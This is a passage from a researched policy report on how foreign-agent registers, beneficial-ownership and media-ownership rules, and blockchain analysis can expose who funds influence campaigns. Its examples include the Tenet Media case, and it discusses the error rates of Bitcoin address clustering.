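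McLennan Ross reports that a registration must name everyone directly involved in the influence activity, but not suppliers who merely make it possible, such as an event caterer. By that reasoning, a person who prompts a model to write articles for the activity would have to be named, but the AI company and the web host probably would not.

### US states and the EU proposal

Arkansas, Texas, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Nebraska passed foreign-influence laws in 2025. According to *A New Year and a Renewed Focus on Foreign Influence Laws*, a survey by the law firm Foley & Lardner, these laws apply to countries the federal government designates as adversaries: China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The Texas law covers lobbying for companies that one of these countries owns, even in part. The state laws lack some or all of FARA's commercial, legal and lobbying exemptions.

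Requiring registration only for a list of adversaries makes the rule easy to apply, but it leaves out every other government. Israel's chatbot campaign, for example, would not appear on these registers. The rule does cover Russian and Chinese operations, but the people running them have the strongest reasons to stay hidden.

Agents of these countries, or of terrorist organisations on the State Department's list, must register in Nebraska and report their activities and finances if they do certain kinds of work there. The *Report on the Administration of the Foreign Adversary and Terrorist Agent Registration* (Nebraska Attorney General's Office, 2026) covers October 2025 to March 2026 and lists no registrants, foreign principals or agreements.

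The EU's rules are still a proposal, so there are no results to compare. In December 2023 the European Commission published a draft directive that would require people and firms paid to influence EU policy for non-EU governments to join national registers. It lists communication campaigns among the activities covered, so it could apply to a public relations firm running a network of websites. More than 200 civil society organisations had objected to the plan earlier that year, fearing that it would stigmatise groups with foreign grants and help governments justify using foreign-agent laws against their critics, as in Russia and Georgia.

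The Commission delayed the draft and carried out an impact assessment. The published version covers paid services for a foreign government rather than foreign funding as such, and it excludes core grants that an organisation would receive whether or not it lobbied. It also replaces criminal penalties with administrative ones and requires member states to ensure that registration has no adverse consequences. These changes protect independent groups, but they also give a covert outlet the obvious defence that its money was general support. A directive creates no register until member states write it into national law, so there are no entries yet from which to judge the compromise.

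### How to read an empty register

An empty register may mean that nobody is doing the work it covers, that people are breaking the law, or that the law does not cover what they do. The number of entries is not enough to distinguish these explanations, and in a small state it is almost useless as evidence.

Nebraska's register of agents for foreign adversaries is empty, and it probably would be even if residents complied as well as FARA registrants do. FARA has about 550 registrants nationwide, and Nebraska has about 0.6% of the US population, so about three registrants would be Nebraskan if they were spread evenly. If one in ten of those worked for an adversary, the expected number on Nebraska's register would be 0.3, and the register would be empty about three times in four. The one-in-ten share is a guess, and FARA registrants cluster around Washington, which would lower the expected number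 further. The empty register therefore doesn't show that the state is free of foreign influence or that agents there are hiding.

Canada's official estimate is a better benchmark, though officials had to guess how many undeclared arrangements exist. If the register still has only dozens of entries a year after the October deadline, either the estimate was badly wrong or many people have not registered.

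Cases that investigators find independently are much stronger evidence. Suppose researchers collected 50 documented operations aimed at one country and checked each against that country's law. If 30 did not have to register, 18 had to but had not, and two had registered, then narrow drafting of the law would explain more of the missing registrations than noncompliance. The sample would omit undiscovered operations, so it could not show the total amount of activity.

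Contract start dates on late filings would help to identify non-compliance. If a prosecution prompts many registrations for contracts that began years earlier, people were failing to register while the duty applied to them. Canada's entries have a field for the dates of each arrangement, which would make it easier to tell old work from new than it was after the Manafort indictment.

Replies to official enquiries could show whether the trigger is too narrow, for example if an organisation openly describes foreign ties that the law does not cover. Australia's committee saw signs of a drafting problem in officials' difficulty proving control. But it also listed ignorance of the law, deliberate evasion, generous readings of the exemptions and weak enforcement as possible causes, and did not estimate how much each contributed.

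The law may also change behaviour without producing a register entry. The Confucius Institute in Sydney altered its governance after the provisional notice, and officials then decided that it no longer met the definition. The scheme appears to have had an effect that the register does not record. Similarly, the fall in the number of Chinese companies on the Australian register could reflect less influence work, less reporting or a restructuring of the companies.

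None of the newer schemes is known to have registered an AI content producer. Nebraska's register has no entries, and Canada's first 11 entries do not mention AI. The British and Australian totals do not show how registrants make their content, so some registrants could be using AI.

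## Ownership registers for companies and media outlets

Company law and money-laundering law require most companies to tell a government who owns them. The duty applies in any industry, whether or not a company works for a foreign state, so a firm that runs AI-written news sites can't avoid it by denying that it is anyone's agent. The register entry gives investigators a name to start from, though it may not be the real owner's, depending on how the law defines an owner and whether anyone checks the entry.

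### Who files, who checks and who may look

A company files its own entry, and its directors must identify its beneficial owners, report them, and correct the entry when something changes. The usual threshold for beneficial ownership is 25% of the company. Transparency International EU's policy brief *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026) applies that threshold to shares, votes and any other form of ownership. It also includes people who control or benefit from the company in some other way, often through a chain of other firms or trusts. Britain's threshold is more than 25%. *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026), a guide from Companies House, the British company registry, also includes people who can appoint or remove directors and people who influence key decisions without any formal ownership.

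An ownership threshold spares companies from listing every small shareholder, but five partners with 20% each all fall below it. If nobody else controls the company, EU law requires it to report its senior managers instead, so an entry can be complete and correct without naming any owner.

Company registries have often stored whatever companies sent in without checking it. Britain changed this with a 2023 law, summarised in Companies House's *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act* (2024). The registrar must now keep the register accurate and free of misleading entries, and since 4 March 2024 has been able to query new filings and remove false information. In the EU, banks must compare what a customer tells them with the register and report any difference. This catches careless errors better than lies, since a company that has deceived the registry will probably give its bank the same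 false information.

Police and financial investigators can read the entries, while public access varies by country. Public access has sometimes proved useful. In 2018 Transparency International's Czech branch used Slovakia's public register to show that the Czech prime minister was the sole beneficiary of a major agricultural company. Transparency International's Brussels office also points to Luxembourg, where more companies were struck off than created in 2020, the year after the register opened, for the first time in the country's history. Some owners may have left to keep their names off the register, although 2020 was an unusual year for business everywhere.

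### A 24% stake that gives control

Suppose Anna owns 60% of company X, and X owns 40% of an online news outlet. Her indirect share of the outlet is 60% × 40% = 24%. This is just below the threshold, so under a pure ownership test the outlet would not have to report her.

But Anna has a majority in X, so she decides how X votes its entire 40% stake in the outlet. A control test is meant to catch this. The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, which applies from July 2027, makes both tests compulsory, a requirement that the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) calls a "dual assessment". The ownership test covers stakes of 25% or more. Under the control test, anyone who owns more than half of a company controls it. If that company directly holds at least 25% of another business, the person who controls it counts as a beneficial owner of that business. X holds 40%, so the outlet must report Anna.

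British law reaches much the same result by treating X's whole stake as Anna's, because she has the majority in X. But if X is itself a British company, the outlet's entry will normally name X, and readers have to open X's entry to find Anna.

Anna could try to avoid both tests by selling enough of X to leave herself with exactly half. Her share of the outlet would then be 20%, and she would no longer have a majority in X. She would still count as a controller if she kept another form of control, such as the right to appoint most of X's board, but such rights are often in private shareholders' agreements that never reach the registry.

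If Anna transfers her 60% to a nominee, Ben, who privately agrees to vote as she tells him, she still controls X in law and the outlet should still report her. But only the two of them know about the agreement. The register shows Ben's real name, real date of birth and correct 60% stake, and a check of his passport finds nothing wrong.

Some nominees work openly as professionals, such as the Italian trust companies that manage assets for clients under a mandate. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Anti-money laundering* (2026) announced a ruling that people with a legitimate interest may find out who stands behind these mandates. The legal journal eucrim's *ECJ* explains that the Court accepted the intrusion on privacy because knowing who ultimately owns assets makes them harder to misuse. The ruling gives outsiders a way to reach information that a professional trustee has on file,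 but Ben has no such file.

Finally, Anna puts a foreign holding company, H, between herself and X. H is in a country where the public can't look up owners. The outlet's directors are supposed to trace ownership through H to Anna, and an honest filing would still name her. If H doesn't answer their letters, they may report one of the outlet's managers instead.

An outsider who reads the entries for the outlet and X would see X, H, H's country, a manager's name and perhaps the size of each stake, but not Anna. Investigators could still notice that a holding company in a distant financial centre is an odd owner for a local newspaper, and they could look for H's name in leaks, court papers and sanctions lists. Older entries would help even more, because they might show Anna selling to H a week before the outlet launched.

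### The United States exempts its own companies

The United States adopted an ownership register late and has nearly abandoned it. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021, and companies began filing in 2024 with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury agency. The rule initially covered about 32 million companies, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. The public never had access, because Congress designed the database for investigators and for banks checking their customers.

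After several court injunctions, the Treasury stopped enforcing the Act against American companies on 2 March 2025. An interim rule later that month exempted every company formed in the United States. The Act then covered only about 20,000 foreign companies that had registered to do business there, roughly one in 1,600 of the companies it originally covered. A final rule in August 2026 made the exemption permanent.

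The exemption depends on where a company was formed, not on who owns it. A Russian who sets up a company in Delaware does not have to report anything, but one who registers an existing Cypriot company there does. Owners who want to stay hidden will presumably form a company in Delaware. Foreign companies also no longer have to report their American owners.

Supporters of the change stress the burden on businesses. Warren Davidson, a Republican congressman from Ohio, argued that the Act imposed costly paperwork on millions of small business owners and did little to catch the criminals it was meant for (Office of Rep. Warren Davidson, 2026). The burden was real, and most of those 32 million companies had nothing to hide. But it can't explain why FinCEN also announced that it would delete American owners' existing filings, since those owners had already done the paperwork. Privacy is the better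 argument for deletion.

Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued in October 2026 to restore the ownership reporting duty and stop the deletion of records. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026) states that the rule exempts 99.9% of businesses and that the lost records might include evidence of unsolved crimes. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* states that it is unclear whether FinCEN has begun deleting records, and that the suit does not change anyone's duties for now. If the states win, domestic companies may have to file again.

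In a separate challenge, a small-business association that lost in a federal appeals court in December 2025 has asked the U.S. Supreme Court to hear its case against the Act itself. The docket for *National Small Business United v. Bessent* (2026) records that the administration filed a brief opposing review in August 2026, even though it had exempted nearly everyone.

For now, banks hold the main American records of company ownership. Financial institutions still have to collect owners' names when a company opens an account, and Bisanz and colleagues note that FinCEN called this an important control. FinCEN must also revise that rule to fit the exemption. Reporters and researchers have no right to see bank files, so an American company behind a network of websites can keep its owners' names out of any federal record open to journalists.

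### Europe closes its open registers

The EU opened its company ownership registers to the public, then partly closed them again. A 2015 directive required member states to set up registers, but the public had to show a "legitimate interest" to see them, and each state could decide what that meant. A 2018 amendment opened the registers to everyone. In November 2022 the Court of Justice struck down the amendment's public access provision in a case from Luxembourg.

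The Court objected that anyone could look up an owner and learn something about their wealth, whatever they meant to do with the information. It found this a disproportionate interference with the rights to private life and the protection of personal data, even though fighting money laundering was a legitimate aim. It added that journalists and civil society organisations working against money laundering do have a legitimate interest in access.

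One of the plaintiffs argued that publication exposed owners to kidnapping. Transparency International EU, which campaigns for open registers, considers this overstated because the registers don't show a person's wealth and usually allow a business address. It also sees no evidence that disclosure leads to privacy problems, but this doesn't fully answer the Court's reasoning, which did not depend on proof that anyone had been harmed.

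At least eight countries immediately suspended public access to their ownership registers, including for journalists. Fourteen kept access open in principle, but often charged fees, required identification or allowed downloads of only one record at a time.

The Court of Justice of the European Union has since extended this reasoning to ordinary shareholder lists. Seventeen minority shareholders had challenged a Latvian law that put shareholders' names, identity-document details and contact addresses online for anyone to download in bulk. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-798/24* (2026) reports the Court's 3 September ruling that EU law does not allow unconditional publication of this kind, even for a purpose in the general interest. A government therefore can't avoid the 2022 ruling by publishing the details of every shareholder instead of every beneficial owner.

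A 2024 directive again based access to ownership registers on legitimate interest, but added a list of people presumed to have one. *Two months on* (Abbott Pugh, 2026) reports that the list covers reporters, campaign groups and researchers who work on money laundering, and a company's possible business partners. Once a member state approves someone, the approval lasts for a set period and other member states must recognise it.

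The deadline for the detailed rules was 10 July 2026. On 25 September the European Commission sent formal letters to 18 of the 27 member states, including Germany, France, Spain and Poland, because they had not reported full compliance. Two months later Abbott Pugh found new rules in force in only one of the 18, Austria, where officials now have 12 working days to decide on a request. Greece had passed a law but had not yet opened the access route, and Germany, Poland and the Netherlands had bills in parliament. He found no new steps in 11 of the 18. Some countries that received letters, such as France and Luxembourg, already run a version of legitimate-interest access, so a letter doesn't mean a country's register is closed.

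Transparency International tried the system out in 2025 and described what happened in Transparency International's *Countdown to new EU beneficial ownership rules*. Its staff requested data in 14 countries that offered access on these terms:

- Sweden gave access at once through an electronic identity, and Belgium answered within a week.
- France and Austria took about 20 days.
- Hungary took four months and then refused, asking for proof of close ties to the company.
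- Ireland refused the same day, because the request did not link the company to convicted people or to assets in high-risk countries.
- Germany had not replied some six months after the request.

Eight of the 14 charged a fee or planned to, from €1.65 for an extract in Germany to €200 for a general access agreement in Finland. Nearly every online portal required a national or EU electronic identity, which excludes reporters from elsewhere. Successful requests returned an owner's name, date of birth and, except in Spain, the size of the stake. No country supplied past entries, which would be needed to reveal Anna's sale to H. The new directive requires states to provide them.

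For investigators of influence campaigns, the purpose of their request matters more than the fee. The presumption of legitimate interest covers people whose work concerns money laundering or the crimes behind it, and covert propaganda is often not a crime. A reporter who wants to know who owns a fake newspaper may therefore have to present the inquiry as one about money laundering. That is easier when the suspected sponsor is under EU sanctions, as the Social Design Agency is, than when it is a friendly government, because EU law now counts sanctions violations among the crimes that can give rise to money laundering.

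The wait of twelve working days is also a problem, because some of the Storm-1516 team's stories need only a few days and a throwaway site.

Some open registers may become less accessible. Estonia lets anyone search by person as well as by company, which can reveal that two apparently unrelated businesses have the same owner. Its cabinet acknowledged in November that the country had missed the EU deadline for new rules. Teige (2026), in *Estonia Misses EU Deadline on Company Ownership*, reports that under these rules owners could learn that a journalist had looked them up, though not which one. Estonia has few investigative reporters, so an owner might guess who it was. Czechia closed its public register completely in December 2025 until it could put the new procedures in place, according to Kyckr, which sells company data.

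Better access to registers also doesn't help when entries are missing. Transparency International's *EU court ruling on beneficial ownership registers*, written a year after the 2022 judgment, questioned whether the French data were complete.

### Britain checks identities

Britain kept its register open and is trying to make it more accurate. Since 18 November 2025, directors have had to prove who they are before they can form a company, through either a government login service or an authorised agent such as an accountant. People with significant control have 14 days after the company's formation to do the same. Existing directors and controllers had a year to verify their identities.

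At the end of June 2026, only 55% of directors and 42% of controllers had given Companies House a verified identity, according to *Millions of directors still unverified* (Geary, 2026). Compliance had risen by the deadline. *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (Salvador, 2026) reports that 88.1% of companies had met the requirements by 11 November and that another 11.4% were on a route towards compliance or enforcement. These figures count companies while June's counted people, so the improvement is not quite as large as it looks. In September, the Insolvency Service announced the first prosecutions in *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026).

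Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reports more than 75,000 corrections to personal data and 14,000 inaccurate addresses for controllers. The corrections equal about 0.6% of the 12 million verified appointments. This low rate suggests that misspelt names and wrong birthdays are uncommon. It doesn't measure the share of companies that list the wrong owner, because identity checks confirm that a person exists, not that they control the company.

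Even so, the identity check makes some kinds of deception harder. An operator can no longer put an invented person in charge of a new British company, and someone who lends their name to hundreds of companies now does so under one verified identity. CORRECTIV followed a trail from the Doppelgänger campaign to a London address where many companies are registered. That trail would be easier to follow if each company there had a director whom investigators could find.

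Identity checks still have a gap when the registered controller of a British company is another company. The law provides for a check on one of the controlling company's officers, since a company has no human identity to check. The law firm Mishcon de Reya noted when the government set the timetable that this requirement would start later, and such officers were not among the groups that Companies House listed as subject to the checks in November 2026.

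### Rules written for media

General company registers don't record which companies publish news. The European Media Freedom Act, an EU regulation, tries to fill that gap for anyone whose profession is to provide a media service under their own editorial responsibility. Its Article 6 has applied in full since 8 August 2025. Outlets that provide news and current affairs must make the following easy for their audience to find:

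- their legal name and contact details
- any direct or indirect owner whose shareholding allows influence over operations and strategy, including a state or public body
- their beneficial owners, as EU money-laundering law defines them
- the total they received in the year from state advertising, and the total advertising revenue from public authorities or entities outside the EU.

The ownership line is wider than the 25% rule because it depends on influence, not on a fixed percentage. In the earlier example, the outlet would have to name X, and probably Anna, without any calculation. Government-controlled entities count as public, so money from a state broadcaster or a ministry's agency should appear in the last item.

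That last item has a serious gap because it covers only advertising revenue. A foreign government can also support an outlet through a grant, a consultancy contract, a fee for producing videos, or a loan that nobody expects to be repaid. Whether the support is disclosed can therefore depend largely on what the parties call the money. Havas described its 2026 payments to Clock Tower X as advertising, but it could have described them differently.

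Member states must also have a regulator or other authority develop a national media ownership database with the same information. With a working database, a researcher could find every outlet that names a particular owner without checking each website. The regulation sets no fine for an outlet that ignores Article 6, so any penalty depends on national law.

The European Media Freedom Act gives outlets a reason to comply with its ownership rule. Under Article 18, a news provider can declare to a very large platform that it meets the rule, that it is editorially independent of governments, political parties and entities financed by foreign states, and that it does not publish AI-generated content without human review or editorial control. A platform that accepts the declaration normally has to give the outlet its reasons and 24 hours to respond before removing or restricting its content. This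 could help small independent publishers. A front organisation could gain the same protection by making a false declaration, but that would leave a written record under somebody's name.

A separate regulation on the transparency and targeting of political advertising has applied to paid political messages since 10 October 2025. Each advertisement must carry a label naming the sponsor and, where relevant, the entity that ultimately controls the sponsor. A fuller notice must include how much the sponsor spent, whether the money was public or private, and whether it came from inside or outside the EU. In the three months before an election, sponsors from outside the EU may not buy political advertising services, except for foreign residents who have the right to vote in that election.

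The definition of advertising could cover a good deal of AI content. Editorial material is normally exempt, unless somebody pays a third party specifically to produce or publish it. A fabricated story about a candidate would therefore seem to count as advertising if Moscow paid to place it on a fake French newspaper. Nobody involved would label it, so a more realistic target is the agency or influencer in the EU who takes the job without asking much about the client, despite now having a legal duty to ask.

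Publishers and intermediaries rely mainly on what sponsors tell them and have to correct only obvious errors. Google and Meta, two of the largest sellers of online advertising, stopped carrying political advertising in the EU before the rules took effect. Their withdrawal made it harder to buy political advertising openly on their services and left researchers with fewer labelled advertisements to study, but it did not affect unlabelled posts and websites.

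### Tenet Media

Tenet Media, a Tennessee company that published videos by well-known right-wing American commentators, is a useful test of all these registers because prosecutors have already described its hidden funding in detail. In a September 2024 indictment, federal prosecutors in New York accused two Moscow-based employees of RT, Kostiantyn Kalashnikov and Elena Afanasyeva, of secretly financing and directing the company. They are charged with conspiracy to violate FARA and conspiracy to commit money laundering. People made the videos, but the same payment route would work for a company that published AI-written articles.

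According to the indictment, Tenet received about $9.7 million between October 2023 and August 2024 through shell companies in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Mauritius. This was nearly 90% of its bank deposits. At least one transfer carried a note about buying iPhones. Commentators who asked who their backer was were told about a wealthy European financier named Eduard Grigoriann, who did not exist. Tenet posted nearly 2,000 videos, which drew more than 16 million views on YouTube.

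Both defendants were at large when prosecutors announced the case. American courts don't normally try people who have never appeared before them, so a jury may never hear the allegations. The indictment did not charge Tenet's founders, although it alleges they knew the money was Russian. It also did not charge the commentators, several of whom said they had been deceived.

The Tenet case involves payments for videos rather than a purchase of shares, which largely determines the result of the test. The test assumes that the founders held the company and uses a hypothetical British or European equivalent for registers that don't apply in Tennessee.

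| Register | What it would have shown |
|---|---|
| US ownership database | Nothing in time, and afterwards only the founders |
| British company register | The founders, free of charge, to anyone |
| EU ownership registers | The founders, to a reporter with an accepted legitimate interest |
| Media Freedom Act, Article 6 | The founders; RT's money only if the company treated it as foreign state advertising |
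| EU political advertising rules | A sponsor on any video that counted as paid political advertising, probably the invented financier |
| FARA | RT, the agreement and the payments, if Tenet had registered truthfully |

The American entry is the weakest even without the 2025 exemption. Tenet was formed in 2022, and companies formed before 2024 had until 1 January 2025 to report their owners, nearly four months after the indictment. The shell companies would not have had to file, because a foreign company had to report only if it registered to do business in a US state, and sending a wire transfer doesn't require registration. None of the three countries where the shells were based offered the public a searchable list of owners.

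British identity checks would have caught one part of the deception if Grigoriann had needed to appear as a director or controller, because he would have needed a passport. But RT had no reason to give him shares when it could just pay the invoices.

Under a strict reading, the British test for a person with significant control might have covered someone at RT, because it includes people who influence a company's key decisions without owning any of it. The indictment alleges that RT employees edited, posted and directed content from inside the company's own systems. But the company would have had to report that person itself, and a founder willing to disclose RT's role could have registered under FARA.

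The bank had more information about Tenet's funding than any register did. Tenet made political videos, but the bank could see that nearly all of Tenet's income came from trading companies in three countries, with payment notes about electronics. Banks can report suspicious patterns to the authorities, but those reports are confidential. The public learned of the payments from the indictment, ten months after Tenet launched.

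### Paying without owning, and publishing without a company

In the documented campaigns, states normally control outlets by paying them. As far as the leaked files show, the GRU holds no shares in anything John Mark Dougan owns; it sent him money and he ran the sites. An ownership register can correctly list an editor as an outlet's sole owner while one foreign customer pays all the bills. Most small businesses with a single large client are in the same position, which is why company law doesn't treat a customer as an owner.

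A rule requiring news outlets to name any source of more than, say, a quarter of their annual income would fit better. Tenet's entry would have listed the shell companies, and a reader might have wondered why a Turkish trading firm was paying for American political commentary. But many independent newspapers in exile depend on one or two foreign foundations, and publishing a main donor's name can put staff or relatives at home in danger.

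Other operations have no company to put on a register. Anyone can open a website without forming one, and the hundreds of CopyCop sites mostly needed a domain name, a host and a template. The Hanover Institute isn't a legal entity either, and readers know who pays for it because Piro registered under FARA. The Media Freedom Act applies to individuals as well as firms, so a lone publisher of news in the EU would have to post a name and contact details. But if the site gives a false name or none, the authorities have no company to fine, director to disqualify or registered address to visit, and have to start from the domain name.

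## How blockchain analysis links payments to people, and how often it errs

An operator who publishes without a company still collects a fee, and a fee paid in cryptocurrency usually leaves a permanent public record without names. Blockchain analysis first groups the addresses that seem to have one controller, then looks for outside evidence of who that is. The grouping relies on rules of thumb about how people use their wallets, and those rules sometimes combine addresses that belong to different people.

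### A Bitcoin payment, step by step

A blockchain is a list of transactions that many computers hold in identical copies. An entry on Bitcoin's blockchain shows the sending and receiving addresses, the amounts and the time. Each address has a private key, a secret number that works like a password, and whoever has it can spend what the address has received. One person may use hundreds of addresses.

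A Bitcoin wallet holds separate sums from earlier transactions rather than a single balance, and it has to spend each sum whole. Suppose an agency owes a freelancer 0.05 bitcoin, and its wallet holds 0.03 at address A and 0.04 at address B. Neither sum is enough, so the wallet spends both. It sends 0.05 to the freelancer's address C and 0.0199 in change to a new address D, which the agency also controls. The remaining 0.0001 is the network fee. An outsider can see A and B going in and C and D coming out, but the transaction doesn't mark which output was the payment.

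*A Fistful of Bitcoins* (Meiklejohn, Pomarole and colleagues, 2013) used two rules to infer which addresses share an owner. The common-input rule, which earlier researchers had already used, applies when one transaction spends money from two addresses, A and B. It assigns both to one owner, because a sender needs the private key of every address that money comes from. If the owner of B later spends from B and a third address, E, in one transaction, the rule groups A, B and E into one cluster.

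The change rule assigns D to the payer. In the 2013 version, an output counts as change if it has never appeared on the ledger before and every other output has. If the freelancer gives all clients the same address, C, then C is old and D is new, so the rule identifies D as the change. If the freelancer had also used a fresh address, the rule would give no answer. The freelancer's reuse of an address can therefore expose the agency even if the agency is careful with its own. The amounts also suggest that D is the change, since a payment of 0.0199 would have needed only the 0.03 at A.

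Both rules can fail when two strangers use software to combine their payments in one transaction, which Bitcoin users call a CoinJoin. Suppose A belongs to a nurse who is paying a shop at C, an address the shop has used before, and B belongs to a student who is sending money to a friend's new address, D. The nurse and the student each sign for their own money, so neither needs the other's key. The common-input rule treats them as one person, and the change rule assigns the friend's address to that person as well. Analysts look for signs of joint transactions, such as many outputs of the same size, but one this simple looks much like the agency's transaction.

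*Quality over Quantity* (2026), a paper on detecting illicit Bitcoin flows, describes a safer method called KeyLinker, which links addresses only when they share a public key. Bitcoin has several address formats, and one key can produce an address in each. KeyLinker never links addresses wrongly, but it finds nothing unless someone has reused a key.

### Stablecoins and account-based chains

Stablecoins mostly move on networks such as Ethereum and Tron, which keep a running balance for each address, much as a bank does for each account. An ordinary transfer goes from one address to another, with no joint inputs and no change, so neither Bitcoin rule applies.

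Analysts instead look at how people fund addresses and deposit money at exchanges. An address that holds only stablecoins usually can't send them until someone, often its controller or a paymaster, supplies a little of the network's own coin for the fee. Exchanges also tend to give each customer a deposit address and then move the money into a main wallet. If two addresses pay into the same deposit address, an analyst may infer that one customer owns both. This inference can fail for payrolls, because a freelancer may give a client their deposit address, and the analyst would then treat the client and the freelancer as the same customer.

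Stablecoins also have an issuer, which can freeze them because it runs the program that records who holds them. Tether and Circle, the largest dollar issuers, can block an address so that its tokens no longer move. A freeze doesn't identify anyone, though an owner who wants the money back may have to come forward. In the United States, the GENIUS Act of 2025 requires licensed issuers to be able to carry out orders to freeze tokens. Akin's *Cryptolink newsletter April 2026 updates* (2026) reports that FinCEN and OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, have jointly proposed rules to implement the Act's illicit finance provisions. An issuer based in the sponsor's own country has little reason to help a foreign investigator.

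Chainalysis, which sells tracing software, identified $40.9 billion of illicit cryptocurrency activity in 2024 and found stablecoins in 63% of it, according to *zkMixer* (2025). Outsiders can't easily check these figures because they depend on the company's own labels for who controls which addresses.

### From a cluster to a name

The easiest way to label a cluster of addresses is to do business with whoever controls it. Meiklejohn's team made 344 transactions with exchanges, shops, gambling sites and other services, and recorded the addresses involved. This let them label 1,070 addresses by hand, and clustering then extended the labels to more than 1.8 million. The method requires no legal powers, so a journalist could use it, for example by buying an advertisement from a suspicious website that takes cryptocurrency. It mostly identifies services, since few individuals advertise that they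 accept payment.

Some owners publish their addresses. Charities post theirs to collect donations, and the hacker group LulzSec claimed an address on Twitter. Governments also publish a few in sanctions notices, though *Topological Analysis of Mixer Activities in the Bitcoin Network* (2025) found that only the US Treasury had released the addresses of sanctioned mixing services. Meiklejohn's team gathered more than 5,000 labels that other people had posted but treated them as less reliable than their own, since anyone can post an address under somebody else's name.

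Investigators usually get a person's name from an exchange. An exchange pools the funds of thousands of customers in one cluster, and only the exchange knows whose deposit was whose. Prosecutors can subpoena the customer's identity documents, but journalists can't, so their tracing often stops at the exchange. Meiklejohn and colleagues concluded that an agency with subpoena power would be well placed to identify who was paying whom.

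That conclusion has limits. An account may be in the name of a nominee, and an exchange in another country may ignore the request. If the payer and the freelancer are both customers of one exchange, it can move the money between their accounts on its own books without recording anything on the ledger. The exchange also counts as the controller of its addresses in Meiklejohn's scheme, even though the money belongs to its customers. Readers therefore learn very little about the payer from a news report that a payment "came from an exchange's wallet".

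Exchanges in many countries must also pass customer details to one another. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, extended this duty from banks to cryptocurrency businesses in 2019. Under the travel rule, the sending exchange gives the receiving one the names of both parties. The EU has applied the rule since the end of 2024 to transfers of any size between such businesses, while the American threshold is $3,000. An investigator can then learn the payer's name from the freelancer's exchange. But only the exchanges and the authorities can see this data, and a payer who uses a private wallet has no exchange to send it.

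Data from seized servers can help link payments to a person. *Argumentation Schemes for Blockchain Deanonymization* (2023) reconstructs how American investigators identified an administrator of Wall Street Market, a site for illegal goods. They had data from that site and from an older one, Hansa Market. The administrator, "TheOne", had used the same encryption key as a Hansa customer called "dudebuy", who had given Hansa a wallet for refunds. Investigators could then follow that wallet's payments. According to the paper, the match between the keys is strong evidence. The tracing is harder to assess because some of the money had apparently passed through a mixing service. Analysts "de-mixed" it with an undisclosed company's software, using methods that the complaint doesn't explain.

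### What slows tracing or defeats it

Mixing services take coins from many customers and pay out different ones, so the ledger shows no direct link between a customer's deposit and withdrawal. They need many customers to work. When Meiklejohn's team tried several early ones, BitMix stole their money, and Bitcoin Laundry twice sent them back their own coins, perhaps because it had no other customers.

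Later mixers handled far more money, and researchers have studied them in the same way. *Unmixing the mix* (2025) sent test transactions through two of them to look for patterns that reveal a service's other addresses. *Shedding Light on Complex Bitcoin Mixer Transactions* (2026) reports a 67-fold reduction in the transactions that analysts could not classify. Identifying a mixer's transactions is easier than tracing each customer's money through it, and the mixer's own records are much better for tracing. *Mixed Signals* (Miedema, Lubbertsen and colleagues, 2023) analysed such data on one service's users. Seizing a mixer's records can therefore expose customers long after they paid, although that may be too late to inform voters.

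Among privacy coins, Monero conceals the sender, recipient and amount by default, and Zcash offers this as an option. Recipients often want to swap these coins for something more widely accepted, though, and an analyst can compare the amounts and times of swaps into and out of the coin. The match gets weaker the longer the recipient waits and the more other people make similar swaps.

Transfers between blockchains also break the trail. A service takes a token on one blockchain and releases an equivalent on another, so the payment's record is split between the two. Some services publish enough data to link the records. Otherwise, the analyst has to match amounts and times, and can only estimate the probability that a match is correct.

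Unregulated brokers swap cryptocurrency for cash without asking for identification. Investigators may correctly trace a payment to such a broker and still not identify the customer, because the broker has no customer records to hand over. In 2013 Meiklejohn and colleagues thought that the dominance of a few large exchanges made Bitcoin unattractive for laundering money at scale. But a campaign that pays a few writers and web designers moves much smaller sums, which a single broker could handle.

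### What tests of clustering have found

The 2013 study had little reliable information about who owned which address, so it estimated errors by checking whether addresses labelled as change were used again. A change address should normally receive money only once, so reuse counted as a mistake. At first, 13% of more than four million labels failed this test. Many of the failures came from gambling sites that paid winnings back to the address a bet came from. Excluding those cases cut the rate to 1%. Waiting a day before labelling an address cut it to 0.28%, and waiting a week cut it to 0.17%.

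Despite that seemingly excellent figure, the clustering still produced one giant group of 1.6 million addresses, out of about 12 million then in existence. The group combined separate businesses, including the exchange Mt. Gox, the payment company BitPay and the drugs market Silk Road. A single link is enough to merge two clusters, so a few false links can combine organisations with thousands of addresses each. The team had to tighten the rule again and remove some links by hand.

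Oversized clusters have also appeared on other networks. *Heuristic-Based Address Clustering in Cardano Blockchain* (2025) attributes those on Cardano to false links, probably from transactions signed by several users.

The opposite error is to miss addresses that belong to a wallet. *Ransomware Payments in the Bitcoin Ecosystem* (2018) describes a 2015 test on about 37,000 wallets whose contents were known, in which the common-input rule recovered 68.59% of a wallet's addresses on average. A total based only on the recovered addresses would understate what a sponsor had paid.

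Möser and Narayanan (2021), in *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin*, wrote that researchers lacked ground-truth data on change addresses and so rarely measured the accuracy of their rules for identifying them. They then trained a classifier on the outputs of 26 such rules. *Refining Heuristic-Based Bitcoin Address Clustering with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) follows their cautious practice of merging an address only when the predicted probability that it is change exceeds 0.99. Even with this threshold, errors can still add up over a long chain. If 100 links each had a 99% chance of being right, and errors were independent, the chance that all 100 were right would be 0.99^100, or about 37%.

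Police forces widely use the common-input rule, but researchers have rarely tested it against reliable ground truth, according to Müller, Elsner and colleagues (2026) in *How Reliable Is the Multi-Input Heuristic for Bitcoin Address Clustering*. They built a reusable framework with nine measures of accuracy for such tests.

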